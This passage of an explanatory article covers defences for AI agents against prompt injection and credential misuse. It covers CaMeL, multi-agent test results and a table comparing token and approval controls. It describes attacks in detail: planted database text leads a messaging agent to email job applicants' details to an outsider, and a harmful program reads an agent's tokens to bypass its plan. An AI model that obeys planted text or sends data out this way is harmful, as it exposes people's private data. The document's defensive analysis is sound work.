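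It can still return a false price, and the lawyer would receive it. CaMeL therefore also labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks the labels before every tool call. A company could write a rule against sending data from the customer database to outside addresses, which would apply even if the program includes a step to send it there. Somebody has to write those rules, and the labels can't show whether Marco's price is correct.

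The design works poorly for some requests. If Dana says, "Do whatever Marco asks in his email", the planning model can't write a useful program without knowing what Marco asks. It can prepare for a few likely requests and use the email's content to select among them, but anything unexpected has to go back to Dana.

#### Test results

The original tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a standard collection of agent tasks and attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

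In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that a system of several CaMeL agents can leak data even when each agent follows CaMeL's rules. In the system they built, one agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. Text planted in the database could not change the plans of the database agent or the coordinator. But the coordinator put a summary of the data into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

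Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. They tested it with five models on a version of AgentDojo that they had extended to groups of agents:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The 0.2% shouldn't reassure a company much, because the job applicant test shows that an attacker who targets the gap between agents can succeed. In another test, with a different group of agents, separate CaMeL protection blocked every attack and the agents still answered every ordinary query correctly. But that test had only five trials, and five failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%.

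Multi-CaMeL made agents somewhat less able to finish their tasks. The drop tended to be smaller for more capable models, and was modest for the strongest. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their CaMeL agents without any rules about where data may go, so the results measure how well the design protects the plan, but not how much a full set of rules would reduce task completion.

### One agent and four failures

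Suppose Dana's agent can now use her mail, the customer database and her company's code. The table shows how much each control would help in four cases: she approves a malicious tool, an intruder breaks into the vendor that stores the agent's tokens, the agent reads misleading text, or she stops using the agent and forgets about its access. For the last case, the table shows whether the control would end that access.

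| Control | Malicious tool | Vendor breached | Misleading text | Forgotten grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived access tokens | No | If refresh tokens are safe | No | If nothing renews them |
| Refresh tokens that change at every use | No | Against old copies | No | No |
| Tokens tied to a key | No | If the key is out of reach | No | No |
| MCP's ban on passing tokens through | Keeps the tool's token from working elsewhere | No | No | No |
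| Employer-managed access | If the employer blocks other routes | Speeds up the response | No | If an administrator withdraws it |
| Permission for a single task | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Yes |
| Human approval | If Dana spots the problem | No | If Dana reads the request | No |
| Approved tools at fixed versions | If the review catches it | No | No | No |
| CaMeL and similar designs | Only against the tool's text | No | Yes, for the agent's plan | No |

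A malicious mail tool is hard to stop once it is installed, because the agent has to give it the user's messages for it to work. The useful controls apply earlier, when someone decides whether to allow the tool. After installation, narrow permissions can at least keep it from accessing the customer database.

If an intruder breaks into the vendor, controls on the agent's decisions make no difference. Tokens tied to a key help most if the vendor stores the keys in separate hardware. Otherwise, the loss depends on what each token allows and how quickly someone cancels it.

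When misleading text causes an agent to make a harmful request, the request comes from the token's rightful holder. CaMeL addresses this failure directly, but if the agent can run programs on a computer that holds its tokens, a harmful program can read the tokens and bypass CaMeL's plan. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what their programs can reach. To solve this problem, the sandbox would have to exclude the agent's own credentials.

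The forgotten grant takes the least technology to prevent. If the agent's permission expires when its task ends, Dana won't leave it active after she loses interest. An administrator can easily revoke access through an employer's identity system, but won't know that she has stopped using the agent unless someone checks.

Limiting permission to a single task is the only control that helps in all four columns, but it is also the one for which NIST is still looking for a general method.

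### Usefulness and restriction

One argument for broad access is that restrictions make agents less useful. An agent that can't open Dana's mail, for example, can't tell her why a sale is late. Carleton writes that having to authorize every server separately slows companies down and pushes people towards "brittle workarounds". NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure way is also the easy way. Staff at a strict employer may therefore use agents on personal accounts, which the employer can't control.

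The first argument for restricting agents is that a breach can harm people who never chose to use one, such as the Vimeo users whose addresses leaked through Anodot or the Vercel customers who had to replace their keys because of one employee's assistant. Dana benefits from a capable agent every day, but these people would probably accept a less helpful one. Some of the harm, such as a leaked customer list, also can't be undone.

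Several controls hardly involve this trade-off. Dana wouldn't notice whether her agent's tokens were tied to a key, and employer-managed access would save her a series of consent screens. The extra work falls on vendors and administrators, so it is hard to see why a company would refuse these controls for its users' sake.

Controls on the agent's decisions do create this conflict. The results for multi-CaMeL suggest that it may ease as models improve, although people may give better models harder and less predictable work. For now, a company could reasonably let an agent read fairly widely for a task but require approval before it sends anything outside, changes payment details or publishes code. Dana would lose some time on those actions, and an occasional misleading email would still produce a wrong summary.
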